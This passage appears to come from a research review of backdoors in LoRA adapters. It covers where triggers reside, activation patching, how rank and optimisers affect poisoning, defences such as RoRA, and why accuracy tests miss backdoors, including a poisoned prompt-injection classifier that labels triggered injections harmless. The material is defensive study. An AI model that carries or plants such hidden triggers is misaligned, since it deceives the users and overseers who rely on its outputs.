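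Liu and colleagues combined a backdoor adapter that modified only the feed-forward block with separate adapters for ordinary tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with commonsense adapters that modified only attention, the backdoor worked 94–97% of the time. With similar combinations on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it worked only 0.2–1.5% of the time. When the task adapter also modified the feed-forward block, the rate on Qwen was 97–98%.

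Despite this failure, feed-forward updates may be able to hold a backdoor alone in Qwen. The same results list about 98% for another Qwen combination with identical labels, which took its attention updates from the task adapter and its feed-forward updates from a backdoor adapter. A difference in how the adapters were trained or combined may explain the failure better than the backdoor's location does.

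### Swapping activations between two adapters

Deleting an update changes the model on every input and can leave it in a state that training never produced. Activation patching is more selective because it keeps all the weights and replaces the outputs of chosen matrices while the model processes a particular input.

Lelle applied it to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 28 layers, using two adapters for the prompt-injection task. One had only clean training data and the other had 25 poisoned examples. The procedure for each kind of matrix, such as down_proj, was as follows:

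1. Run the clean adapter on 30 prompt injections with the trigger in front, and record the matrix's outputs in every layer.
2. Run the poisoned adapter on the same 30 inputs. It labelled 22 of them harmless, an attack success rate of 73.3%.
3. Run the poisoned adapter again, but replace the matrix's outputs in four neighbouring layers with the recorded ones. The rest of the model computes as usual from whatever it receives.
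4. Count how many injections the model still labels harmless. A sharp fall means that the trigger's effect depended on the outputs replaced.
5. Move the window along by one layer and repeat, which gives 25 windows in total.

| Matrix | Lowest attack success rate | Layers in that window | Average over all windows | Windows below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down_proj | 3.3% | 18–21 | 27.6% | 13 of 25 |
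| gate_proj | 10.0% | 17–20 | 37.1% | 6 of 25 |
| v_proj | 46.7% | 20–23 | 60.5% | 0 of 25 |

With clean down_proj outputs in layers 18–21, only one of the 30 attacks succeeded. Lelle concludes that the feed-forward blocks in roughly layers 14–25 carry the trigger response, that down_proj is the strongest single cause, and that the value projection is not involved.

The conclusion about the value projection is too strong. Replacing its outputs in the best window stopped 8 of the 22 successful attacks, so it had some effect, though a weaker one than the others. Lelle also did not patch the query, key, output or up projections. Since query and key updates were enough for a backdoor in Liu and colleagues' experiments, testing the value projection alone cannot rule out a backdoor in the attention layers.

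The ranking of down_proj above gate_proj is also hard to interpret. Since down_proj comes last in the block, replacing its output removes everything the block contributed, whichever of the three updates produced it. Replacing the output of gate_proj changes only one of the two signals that the block multiplies, and leaves the poisoned adapter's effect on the other, from up_proj, in place. We would therefore expect down_proj to have the larger effect even if its own update encoded nothing about the trigger.

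The rule might not be in the feed-forward updates. A poisoned attention update could detect the trigger, with the feed-forward blocks in later layers merely responding to its signal. Replacing those blocks' outputs would then stop the attack even though the rule was in the attention update. The recorded outputs also come from a model that normally recognises injections, so they may add evidence for the correct label as well as remove evidence for the wrong one. Patching identifies a route that the trigger's effect takes through the model, but locating the update that produces the effect requires changing the updates themselves, for example by deleting the down_proj updates and keeping those to gate_proj and up_proj.

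Lelle also compared only one clean adapter with one poisoned adapter, on 30 inputs. Each input therefore counts for 3.3 percentage points, and the results for the best down_proj and gate_proj windows differ by only two inputs. Because each window covers four layers, the estimated position of the most important layer can be off by up to three layers.

The starting rate of 73.3% is lower than in the main experiments, where an adapter with 25 poisoned examples succeeded on all 60 injections in the test set. Lelle attributes the difference to the smaller sample and to variation between training runs. But an adapter that succeeds on all 60 injections must also succeed on any 30 of them, so if both figures came from the same adapter and test set, some other part of the setup must have differed. Repeating the experiment with several adapters and a higher starting rate would give more reliable estimates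 of the sizes of these effects.

### Why the largest weight change can mislead

Before running this experiment, Lelle had looked for the backdoor by comparing the sizes of updates. Across 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters, the average Frobenius norm, adjusted for the dimensions of each matrix, was higher in the poisoned ones by these amounts:

| Block | Matrix | Increase in average norm |
|---|---|---|
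| Feed-forward | gate_proj | 2.9% |
| Feed-forward | up_proj | 2.6% |
| Feed-forward | down_proj | 1.9% |
| Attention | o_proj | 1.4% |
| Attention | k_proj | 1.1% |
| Attention | q_proj | 0.9% |
| Attention | v_proj | 0.4% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Lelle took the growth of gate_proj as a sign that the trigger rule ran through that matrix. Lelle dropped this idea after patching showed that down_proj had a larger effect despite growing less. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, up_proj grew the most instead. Lelle expects down_proj to have the largest effect there too but has not yet tested this.

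The two measures differ because an update's effect depends on more than its size. For a rank-one update, the trigger's effect on the answer is the product of the update's size, the trigger's component along the update's input direction, and the fraction of the resulting change that reaches the answer. Suppose one update has size 4, with a trigger component of 0.5 and a tenth of the change reaching the answer. Its effect is 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. Another update of size 1, with a trigger component of 3 and half of the change reaching the answer, has an effect of 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is 7.5 times as large even though the update is a quarter of the size.

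The norm of the update can also grow for reasons other than the trigger rule. Poisoned examples give the adapter more to learn, and some of the extra change may help preserve performance on the ordinary task or have no effect on the output. An unusually large update is a reason to inspect an adapter more closely, but it is poor evidence that deleting the update would remove the backdoor.

### How compact the location is

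Liu and colleagues deleted or kept the feed-forward updates as a group, without testing individual layers. Their results show that a backdoor can be confined to one kind of block, which is a much weaker claim than that it occupies a few matrices. In Lelle's adapters, for example, the feed-forward blocks account for 84 of the 196 insertion sites.

Lelle almost eliminated the attack by patching a far smaller window, replacing the outputs of four matrices. But 13 different windows each brought the success rate below 30%, and several of them must share no layers with one another, so they cannot all be the one place that holds the rule. A response that builds up over many layers may fail when any one group of layers stops contributing to it, so patching a few sites can be enough to interrupt a backdoor that the adapter stores across many. Monitoring a few sites can also be enough to detect it,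 and Obidov and Guo get their best detection results from a selected 5% of them.

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) provide evidence about how a backdoor spreads across sites. They tested a defence on rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 168 insertion sites. At each site, they compared the update's output on 12 instructions with and without added phrases, found the main direction in which the output changed, and removed that direction from the B matrix. The attack success rate fell from 60.4% to 0%.

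When they removed a single shared direction from all sites of the same width, the rate fell only to 24.2%, or to 9.6% after they matched the size of the edit. The shared direction was nearly at right angles to the individual ones, with an average cosine similarity between 0.08 and 0.14 (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles). A backdoor can therefore be vulnerable to removing one direction at each site even if the sites don't share a direction.

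Polite phrases such as "thank you" worked as well as the real triggers for finding those directions, because both tended to pick out the strongest output direction of the B matrix. The directions therefore can't be equated with the trigger rule. The edit changed the adapter's weights by about 22%, so it may have disabled the backdoor along with much else the adapter had learned.

Fu and Gao also found that a backdoor can be inactive but still partly present. They trained the edited adapters on five poisoned examples, and after one pass the attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time against most of the existing defences they tested. With their basic edit, the training error in that pass was 0.40, compared with 2.27 for a new adapter, which suggests that the edited adapter still contained something useful to the attacker. Liu and colleagues measured 0% after deleting the feed-forward updates,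 but the remaining attention updates may likewise have held part of the rule without being able to produce the behaviour.

A defender who inspects only the attention projections could miss most of a backdoor. Deleting the feed-forward updates is not a reliable repair either, because it would leave an attention-only backdoor untouched. In the 2024 experiment, the model still inserted "Amazon" into 35% of its answers about OpenAI after those updates were deleted.

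## Whether low rank itself favours the attacker

Low rank could favour the attacker by making a backdoor easier to learn, harder to remove or easier to hide. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, if an adapter has too little room to learn a trigger rule reliably, whatever part it does learn might still be hard to detect. How easy a backdoor is to hide depends on which tests the defender runs. How easy it is to learn or remove depends on how training changes the weights, so researchers can study both by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, or by comparing adapters of different ranks.

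### How training on one example affects another

Liang and colleagues argue that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which uses no trigger. They report that their experiments are consistent with both conclusions.

Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly training on one example moves a model's output on another. If ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output f is to each trainable weight when the input is x, the kernel is

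K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Suppose the output on x is too low by e. A gradient descent step on x with small step size η raises the output on x′ by about ηeK(x, x′), where K(x, x′) is the kernel. With η = 0.01 and e = 2, the output on x′ rises by 0.6 if the kernel is 30 and does not change if the kernel is zero. A backdoor needs a large kernel between triggered prompts, so that the rule carries over to new ones, and a small kernel between triggered and ordinary prompts, so that the backdoor stays hidden.

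The analysis rests on strong assumptions. Liang and colleagues treat the network as infinitely wide, in which case the kernel hardly changes during training and its starting value determines what the network learns. They compare two networks that differ only in whether one layer is trained in full or through an adapter. They also assume the adapter's random starting values are small.

A simplified calculation for one layer shows where rank comes in. Let h be the layer's input, and let g list how sensitive the model's output is to each number in the layer's output. If training can change the whole weight matrix, the layer contributes

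(g·g′)(h·h′)

to the kernel, where the primes mark the second example. In an adapter, B starts at zero, so a change to A has no effect at first and only B learns in the first step. The contribution becomes

(α/r)²(g·g′)(Ah·Ah′)

Full fine-tuning therefore compares the two inputs directly, while the adapter compares them after A has compressed each one to r numbers. Compression gives unrelated inputs some overlap. For two inputs of length one at right angles, the direct comparison gives h·h′ = 0. If A's random values are scaled so that the compressed comparison is correct on average, the result in any particular adapter is still typically off by about 1/√r, which is 0.35 at rank 8, 0.25 at rank 16 and 0.06 at rank 256.

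At rank 16, training on a triggered prompt would then move the output on an unrelated ordinary prompt about a quarter as far as the output on the triggered prompt. Clean training examples would correct this spillover, and the correction would work against the trigger rule. A wrong label would also spill over to unrelated inputs, which fits the finding that untargeted poisoning does more damage under LoRA. Liang and colleagues attribute that weakness to LoRA's "over-simplified information geometry".

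Separately, halving the starting value of every entry of A divides the adapter's initial kernel by four, so with the same step size the adapter learns everything more slowly at first, including the trigger. Longer training could therefore remove some of the apparent resistance to backdoors.

Real adapters differ from this picture in two ways that help the attacker. They usually modify many sites, and the errors at different sites partly cancel. If the overlaps at 196 sites were independent and equally important, the average error at rank 16 would be about 0.25/√196, or 0.02. Training also changes A as soon as B is no longer zero, so the adapter's input directions can turn towards the trigger instead of staying random. The infinite-width assumption leaves out most of this change.

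### Backdoor success at ranks 8, 16 and 32

Lelle tested other ranks by training 12 more prompt-injection classifiers on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, six at rank 8 and six at rank 32. For each rank, Lelle used two amounts of poisoned data and three random seeds per amount. With 25 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%, a difference of less than two prompts in a test set of 116.

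Lelle concludes that rank limits the capacity for a backdoor but not for the task. In this experiment, the lower rank did weaken the backdoor before it affected the task, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank helped the attacker. But it is less clear that the rank-8 adapters lacked capacity for the backdoor.

A rank-8 adapter on all 196 sites of this model has 1,568 input directions, far more than a single trigger rule should need. Training time is another possible explanation. Lelle's standard settings are 200 steps with 16 examples each, or 3,200 examples. With 546 clean and 25 poisoned examples, that is about 5.6 passes through the data, so poisoned examples come up only about 140 times. A lower-rank adapter may need more than that. Lelle's rank-16 adapters had a similar success rate, 56.1%, with 19 poisoned examples, so halving the rank reduced the success rate about as much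 as removing six poisoned examples.

The scaling factor, α/r, is unlikely to explain the result. Lelle's standard α is 16. If α stayed at 16 for every rank, the scaling factor was larger at rank 8 (2) than at rank 32 (0.5). If α rose in proportion to rank, the scaling factor was the same for all the adapters.

The task also had an advantage over the backdoor, because the data contained almost 22 clean examples for every poisoned one. Clean accuracy had already levelled off at the lowest rank tested, so the comparison does not show at what rank it would begin to fall. A defender could not rely on rank 8 for protection, since a classifier that passes half of all triggered injections is badly compromised.

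### Trigger rules at rank one

Much smaller adapters can hold a reliable trigger rule. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes 48 rank-one adapters, each attached to a single up_proj matrix. Each adapter has 22,528 parameters, with 5,120 for the input direction and 17,408 for the output direction.

Sixteen of the adapters had a numeric code as their trigger. On prompts held out from training, they responded to the right code 183 times out of 192 (95.3%). They responded 3 times out of 2,880 to the other adapters' codes, 26 times out of 576 to codes that nearly matched their own, and 0 times out of 576 to random codes. The other 32 adapters used common words as triggers. They responded to 97.7% of held-out triggered prompts and 2.0% of control sentences.

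An adapter's ability to distinguish triggered inputs from unrelated ones depends heavily on whether A can learn. In the simplified kernel calculation, a rank-one adapter with a random input direction would affect unrelated inputs about as strongly as triggered ones. The numeric adapters almost never affected unrelated inputs that strongly, because their input direction suited the trigger. The 4.5% response to near-miss codes is the same kind of error as the one in the rank-one worked example, where overlapping text set off the rule.

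The experiment shows that a trigger rule can work with eight or fewer directions. But a rank-one adapter has no direction left for a separate legitimate task, so the experiment does not show how many directions an adapter needs to do both.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) covers a wider range of ranks. In one experiment, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it trained on number sequences from another model and learned to answer in German when a prompt contained a particular name. It learned this with adapters of every rank tested, from 1 to 64, and with full fine-tuning, but in most of the full fine-tuning runs the behaviour disappeared in later passes through the data. LoRA's advantage to an attacker here would be that the model keeps the behaviour after learning it.

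The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, mattered more than the rank. These adapters used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the adapted model never answered triggered prompts in German. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-8B, SGD passed on the behaviour but did not tie it to the trigger name. The kernel formula describes plain gradient descent, but Lelle's adapters, like most others, used a form of AdamW. A mathematical result about how easily LoRA learns a trigger under one optimiser may not hold under the other.

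Clean data can also help limit a harmful behaviour to prompts that contain a trigger. When the researchers trained a model on risky financial advice, it became misaligned on every prompt, behaving in harmful ways its developers did not intend. After they added a trigger and general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger. The model learned from the clean examples when to behave normally, which would also make the backdoor harder to notice.

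How much any resistance helps in practice depends on who controls training. An attacker who trains the adapter, as in Lelle's threat model, can avoid settings that weaken the backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes on data from strangers chooses the settings, so a lower rank might offer some protection against hidden triggers, though Liang and colleagues' results suggest that it would also make the model more vulnerable to plain data corruption.

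### Why clean fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place

Luong and Chen study a different situation, in which an attacker has poisoned the base model and a user fine-tunes it on clean data. This training might overwrite the backdoor, but LoRA usually leaves it working. Luong and Chen argue that this happens mainly because LoRA updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, whereas earlier researchers mostly blamed low rank.

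They make the argument for a linear classifier whose inputs all have length one. Its adapted weights are W_pre + sBA, where W_pre is the poisoned original matrix and s is the scaling factor, normally α/r. On a triggered input, the backdoor gives the attacker's label a higher score than the correct one. The update can reverse this without detecting the trigger if it supports the correct label strongly enough. Their result is that the correct label wins once s exceeds

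s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff)(σ_pre/σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre is the largest singular value of the original weights, and σ_Δ is the largest singular value of BA before scaling. The number ρ_bd, between 0 and 1, measures how effectively the original weights turn the trigger into support for the attacker's label. ρ_eff is ρ_cl minus ρ_tr, where ρ_cl measures how effectively the update supports the correct label on clean inputs and ρ_tr measures how much a trigger can disturb that support.

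The update therefore needs more scaling when the backdoor is strong, when the update is weak compared with the original weights, or when the trigger cancels much of the update's support for the correct label. Suppose σ_pre = 10, σ_Δ = 1, ρ_bd = 0.6, ρ_cl = 0.5 and ρ_tr = 0.2. Then ρ_eff = 0.3 and the threshold is (0.6/0.3) × 10 = 20. With α = 16 and rank 8, the settings Luong and Chen used for BERT and RoBERTa, s is only 2. If the trigger did not disturb the update (ρ_tr = 0), the threshold would fall to 12. If ρ_tr equalled ρ_cl, the theorem would give no guarantee at any scale.

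The proof has a gap. Luong and Chen assume that the backdoor pushes towards the attacker's label with a strength of at least ρ_bd, but the proof requires a strength of at most ρ_bd. Setting ρ_bd to 1 closes the gap, because no input of length one can produce a stronger push. The safe threshold in the example is then about 33.

Rank enters the threshold only through s, which is usually set to α/r. With two possible labels, one well-chosen direction can support the correct label on every input, so even a rank-one update could in theory overcome the backdoor. A task with many labels would generally need more directions, so a tight limit on rank could matter there. Luong and Chen tested only tasks with two labels, where such a limit is least likely to matter.

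### The evidence that rank is not the main obstacle

Luong and Chen had models judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and customer reviews (CR), and decide whether sentences were grammatical (CoLA). They poisoned BERT, RoBERTa and Meta's early LLaMA model until the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the three models, for a trigger made of a rare string of letters. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

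| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 41.7% | 99.8% | 5.4% |
| CR | 62.9% | 97.5% | 4.8% |
| CoLA | 99.8% | 100% | 13.6% |

Full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, does not reliably remove a backdoor. On the two sentiment tasks it removed more of the backdoor than LoRA did, as we would expect if the rank limit mattered. But on the grammar task it removed almost none of the backdoor, and on LLaMA it left the customer-review backdoor working 99.6% of the time.

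A low-rank update can sometimes resist a backdoor better than full fine-tuning. PiSSA and OLoRA are versions of LoRA that start the adapter's matrices from different values. On film reviews with BERT and the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded 42.6% of the time with PiSSA and 35.1% with OLoRA, compared with 77.6% for full fine-tuning and 99.7% for standard LoRA. But when the trigger was a complete sentence, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time with both PiSSA and OLoRA.

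Luong and Chen varied the rank only for RoRA, although varying it for standard LoRA would have been the most direct test of their claim. RoRA stayed effective across ranks from 4 to 32 and was slightly less effective at 64. They kept α at 16 throughout, so raising the rank from 4 to 64 also reduced the training multiplier from 4 to 0.25. The full fine-tuning and standard LoRA figures come from a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, so differences in training may explain some of the gap between those methods and RoRA.

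The evidence that updates are too weak is more direct. Luong and Chen scaled up a standard LoRA update for LLaMA after training. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales and then fell sharply, as expected from the threshold. At s = 128, clean accuracy fell too, so strengthening the update did not solve the problem by itself.

Their explanation for the weakness does not fit every case. They point out that the poisoned models performed well before clean fine-tuning, with BERT scoring 86% on customer reviews, so the adapter had little left to learn. But LLaMA scored only 51% on film reviews, about the same as guessing. Standard LoRA raised its score to around 96%, so the adapter must have learned most of the task, yet the backdoor still worked every time.

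The evidence about direction is weaker still. Luong and Chen compared the main direction of each update with the 32 strongest directions of the original weights and found a low but nonzero similarity. Chance alone would produce a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the closest of 32 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the width of the larger BERT model they used. The comparison also does not identify which original directions respond to the trigger.

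### What RoRA changes

RoRA is designed to make the update stronger and point it in a better direction while keeping its rank low. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the original weights, so that performance on the task depends more on the update. It also penalises overlap between the update and the original weights' singular directions. After training, it enlarges the update in the model's top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights.

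Dropping weights seems to matter most. On film reviews with the sentence trigger, dropping alone reduced LLaMA's attack success rate from 100% to 12.8%, and the complete method reduced it to 11.9%. The overlap penalty alone left it at 98.4%. On RoBERTa, the rate was 87.1% with standard LoRA, 65.7% with dropping alone and 17.1% with the complete method, but 93.8% with the penalty alone.

The penalty's formula may explain its poor results. As written, it covers all the singular directions of the original matrix. If that matrix is square and has full rank, those directions span the entire space, so only a zero update avoids them. The penalty then measures only the size of A and B, and it shrinks the update in every direction without steering it away from the trigger. To have the intended effect, it would have to cover only the strongest original directions.

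RoRA's results also vary with the task and the settings. On the grammar task, the sentence trigger still worked 60.1% of the time on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa. On LLaMA, the attack success rate was 54.1% when RoRA dropped 5% of the original weights and 2.3% when it dropped 10%. Luong and Chen report the best of several runs. A defender who does not know the trigger could not measure the attack success rate, so could not use it to choose the setting or the run.

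When the backdoor is in an adapter instead of the base model, the user can remove it by deleting the file, but this also removes the adapter's legitimate abilities. To keep them, the user could train a second adapter on clean data to suppress the backdoor in the first. The trigger's effect now comes from the first adapter, so the strength of that adapter's update replaces σ_pre in the threshold. If both updates have a largest singular value of 1 and the other numbers in the earlier example stay the same, the threshold falls from 20 to 2, which is the normal scaling factor at rank 8. This calculation assumes that the sound base model does not itself favour the attacker's label, and it has the same simplifications as the linear classifier, but it suggests that a backdoor in an adapter may be easier to overcome than one in the base model.

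Low rank may also help a defender who edits the poisoned adapter directly, as Fu and Gao did. At rank 8, the defender has at most eight output directions to examine at each site, whereas full fine-tuning can change every output direction. This makes the attack easier to suppress but doesn't guarantee permanent removal, since the edited adapters could quickly relearn it.

### Limiting which updates training can reach

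A limit on rank restricts how many directions an update has at each site, but training can still choose which ones. The method in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express* (Polly, 2026) restricts that choice by allowing only updates built from a pool of trusted adapters.

Polly used 196 public adapters for Flan-T5-large, a Google language model. Together they define an affine span, the set of updates obtained by starting from one adapter and adding weighted differences between adapters. Polly limited training to 128 coordinates within that set, so a developer trains 128 numbers instead of all the entries of A and B. Each coordinate can change many sites at once, so the limit applies to the whole adapter. It does not necessarily limit the rank at any one site, because a combination of several low-rank updates can have a higher rank than any of them.

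This works only if adapters for legitimate tasks have enough in common. Polly found that 30–38% of an adapter's weight norm was redundant on the tasks tested, and that the useful part lay in a shared low-dimensional space. Training only the 128 coordinates matched ordinary LoRA on clean classification data but did worse on tasks that the pool covered poorly.

The main poisoning test used label inversion, which teaches the model wrong answers without a hidden trigger. Ordinary LoRA's exact-match accuracy fell to between 3% and 26%, while the restricted method's stayed between 62% and 96% on tasks that the pool covered. Training error was also about 120 times as high on corrupted data as on clean data, which could alert a developer. But testing on clean data would reveal label inversion anyway.

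Polly also tested a backdoor attacker who knew about the restriction and searched for an attack within it. On one task, where the attacker's target behaviour was unlike anything in the pool of trusted adapters, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 100% under ordinary LoRA. On another, where the target behaviour was common among the trusted adapters, it succeeded 85% of the time.

Polly cautions that two tasks are enough to suggest this explanation but not to establish it. The explanation is plausible because an attacker often needs only a normal answer in the wrong place. A prompt-injection classifier, for example, has to be able to output "harmless", so ruling out unfamiliar behaviour would not stop a backdoor from producing that output when the trigger appears.

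The method also requires a trustworthy pool, since a poisoned adapter in the pool could add the attacker's directions to the permitted set. The restriction applies during training, so it can protect a developer who fine-tunes on doubtful data, but not a user who downloads a finished adapter.

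## Why tests of ordinary performance reveal so little

Someone who downloads a finished adapter usually starts by testing how well it does its job. If none of the test inputs contains the trigger, the test can expose a backdoor only through side effects, such as extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. How useful the test is for finding backdoors then depends on how large those side effects are and whether the user could recognise them.

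### A classifier with unchanged accuracy

In Lelle's prompt-injection experiments, the side effects were close to zero. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 546 clean examples and up to 50 poisoned ones, and tested each on the same 116 prompts.

| Poisoned examples | Correct answers (of 116) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 112 | 96.6% | 0% |
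| 5 | 113 | 97.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 112 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 111 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 110 | 94.8% | 100% |

The adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples had exactly the same clean accuracy as the clean adapter, although the trigger always worked on the poisoned adapter and almost never on the clean one.

Accuracy on injections is a more sensitive measure here than overall accuracy. The backdoor makes the classifier answer "harmless", so an accidental activation causes an error only when the prompt is an injection. Yet without the trigger, both adapters caught 55 of the 60 injections, and the adapter with 50 poisoned examples caught 54.

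How Lelle built the training data helps explain this. Lelle added the poisoned examples to the clean data without removing any, so each adapter still learned from all 546 clean examples with their correct labels. The poisoned examples were injections with the trigger in front and the wrong label, so the trigger was the one feature that consistently set them apart. An adapter could fit both kinds of example by learning to respond to the trigger.

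### A narrow transition

The attack went from almost never working with 10 poisoned examples to always working with 25. To see what happened in between, Lelle trained 30 more adapters, three for each count from 15 to 24. Lelle also repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows averages over three adapters for some of the counts.

| Model | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
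|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 1.5B | 19 | 56.1% | 95.4% |
| 1.5B | 22 | 68.9% | 96.8% |
| 1.5B | 24 | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| 7B | 3 | 6.1% | 96.6% |
| 7B | 5 | 25.6% | 97.7% |
| 7B | 7 | 66.1% | 97.7% |
| 7B | 10 | 85.0% | 96.8% |
| 7B | 15 | 96.1% | 97.4% |

On the smaller model, nine extra poisoned examples tripled the attack success rate, while clean accuracy showed no trend. All 30 adapters averaged 95.7% clean accuracy, the same as the clean adapter in the first experiment.

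In the middle of the transition, adapters trained on the same number of poisoned examples could have very different success rates. On the 7B model, five examples produced rates of 3%, 15% and 58%. Lelle attributes this kind of variation to which injections the attacker happens to poison. But the random seed in these experiments also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so any of these three factors could be responsible.

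A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples on the 1.5B model but only 15 on the 7B model. Lelle counts a backdoor as reliable when it works at least 90% of the time with little variation between seeds. Lelle did not test the 7B model with 11 to 14 examples, so it may need fewer than 15.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model during pretraining stayed roughly constant as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and their datasets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They report the same pattern for fine-tuning. If it holds for adapters, the poisoned share of a large training set could be far below the 4.4% in Lelle's data, where 25 examples were poisoned, and there would be even less reason to expect ordinary performance to suffer.

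Poisoning may have had a small side effect on the 7B model. The four clean adapters averaged 98.1% and the 19 poisoned ones about 97.3%, a difference of roughly one prompt in 116. A researcher with 23 adapters can look for such a pattern, but a user has only one adapter to judge, and one of the poisoned adapters scored 98.3%, above the clean average.

### Coding and mathematics adapters

In their 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues had already found that backdoors could leave task scores almost unchanged. Besides the mathematics adapters whose parts they deleted, they trained adapters to write code. The training sets had about 800 mathematics examples and 20,000 coding examples, and poisoned data made up 1–2% of each. They tested the mathematics adapters on MathQA, a set of word problems, and the coding adapters on MBPP, a set of programming problems.

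| Adapter | MBPP | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.4% | 27.67% |
| Clean | 19.8% | 30.22% |
| With the Biden backdoor | 22.0% | 29.28% |
| With the "Amazon" backdoor | 19.4% | 29.85% |

The coding adapter with the Biden backdoor scored higher on MBPP than the clean one, although it cut the positivity of answers about Biden from 73 to 30 out of 100. A user who chose between them by score would have picked the poisoned adapter. The other coding backdoor put "Amazon" into 85% of answers about OpenAI while lowering the MBPP score by 0.4 percentage points.

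These benchmarks were unlikely to expose either backdoor, because solving a programming problem does not require a model to discuss Biden or OpenAI. Adding more programming problems would have measured coding ability more precisely but still would not have tested the triggers.

### How small a fall a test can detect

A test score is an estimate, because a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If an adapter answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

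SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.957 and n = 116, the standard error is √(0.957 × 0.043/116) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so Lelle's score of 95.7% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 92% to just over 99%.

A comparison between two adapters is less certain still, because both scores have errors. If each adapter answers its own independent sample of questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.7 points. To plan a test, the user has to decide how often they will accept a false alarm and how often they want to detect a real fall. The usual choices are a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, which means detecting a real fall four times out of five. For a fall of size δ, the number of questions per adapter is then approximately

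n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall of one point from 95.7%, δ is 0.01 and n is about 6,450, or 56 times the size of Lelle's test set. The formula uses the same p for both adapters, and allowing for the slightly larger variance at 94.7% raises n to about 7,170. With 116 prompts per adapter, the smallest fall the test would detect four times out of five is about 7.5 points, or nearly nine prompts.

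#### Using the same questions for both adapters

Testing both adapters on the same questions reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard for both and their shared mistakes cancel out of the comparison. What matters then is the fraction of questions, d, that exactly one of the adapters answers correctly. The required number becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

Suppose the poisoned adapter gets 2% of questions wrong that the clean one gets right, and the reverse happens on 1%. Accuracy falls by one point, the adapters disagree on 3% of questions (d), and the test needs about 2,340 questions. If the poisoned adapter were wrong in every disagreement, the same one-point fall would give a d of 1%, and about 780 questions would be enough. If the two adapters made mistakes independently, d would be about 8.2% and the number of questions needed would return to roughly 6,450.

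Lelle used the same 116 prompts for every adapter, but even a paired comparison can detect only large changes at that size. If poisoning has no effect on ordinary accuracy, each disagreement between the clean and poisoned adapters is equally likely to go either way. Five disagreements would all go the same way by chance 6.25% of the time, counting both directions, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, the clean adapter would therefore need to beat the poisoned one on at least six prompts and lose on none, which means accuracy would have to fall by more than five percentage points.

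Lelle writes that a user would see "no statistically meaningful difference" between a clean adapter and one trained on data with 50 poisoned examples. That is true of the test a user would run, but the test could miss a drop of several points in accuracy, so it can't show that the two adapters are equally accurate. The average over 30 poisoned adapters is better evidence that the side effects were small, although it covers only those 116 prompts.

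The differences in Liu and colleagues' experiments are also hard to distinguish from noise. The paper gives no error bars, but its MBPP scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test of 500 problems. Each score would then have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two independent scores would have one of about 2.5. The poisoned adapter's lead of 2.2 points is smaller than that, so it doesn't show that poisoning improved the adapter. The clean adapter's gain of 2.4 points over the base model is also smaller, so this test could barely confirm that the clean adapter worked.

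#### Getting more from each question

The formulas assume independent questions. When questions come in related groups, such as several about the same passage, they carry less information than the same number of independent questions. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

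Some models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question can give a different answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, and recommends averaging it away, which can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. This would not help with Lelle's adapters, because they always gave their most likely answer. For one-word answers, Miller suggests recording the probability the model gives to the correct label instead of marking each answer right or wrong. A user could then notice a drop in an adapter's confidence before it made more mistakes.

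Many published evaluations don't check whether differences in score are statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test scores, re-analysed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. An adapter's advertised score usually deserves at least as much caution as the scores in that ranking.

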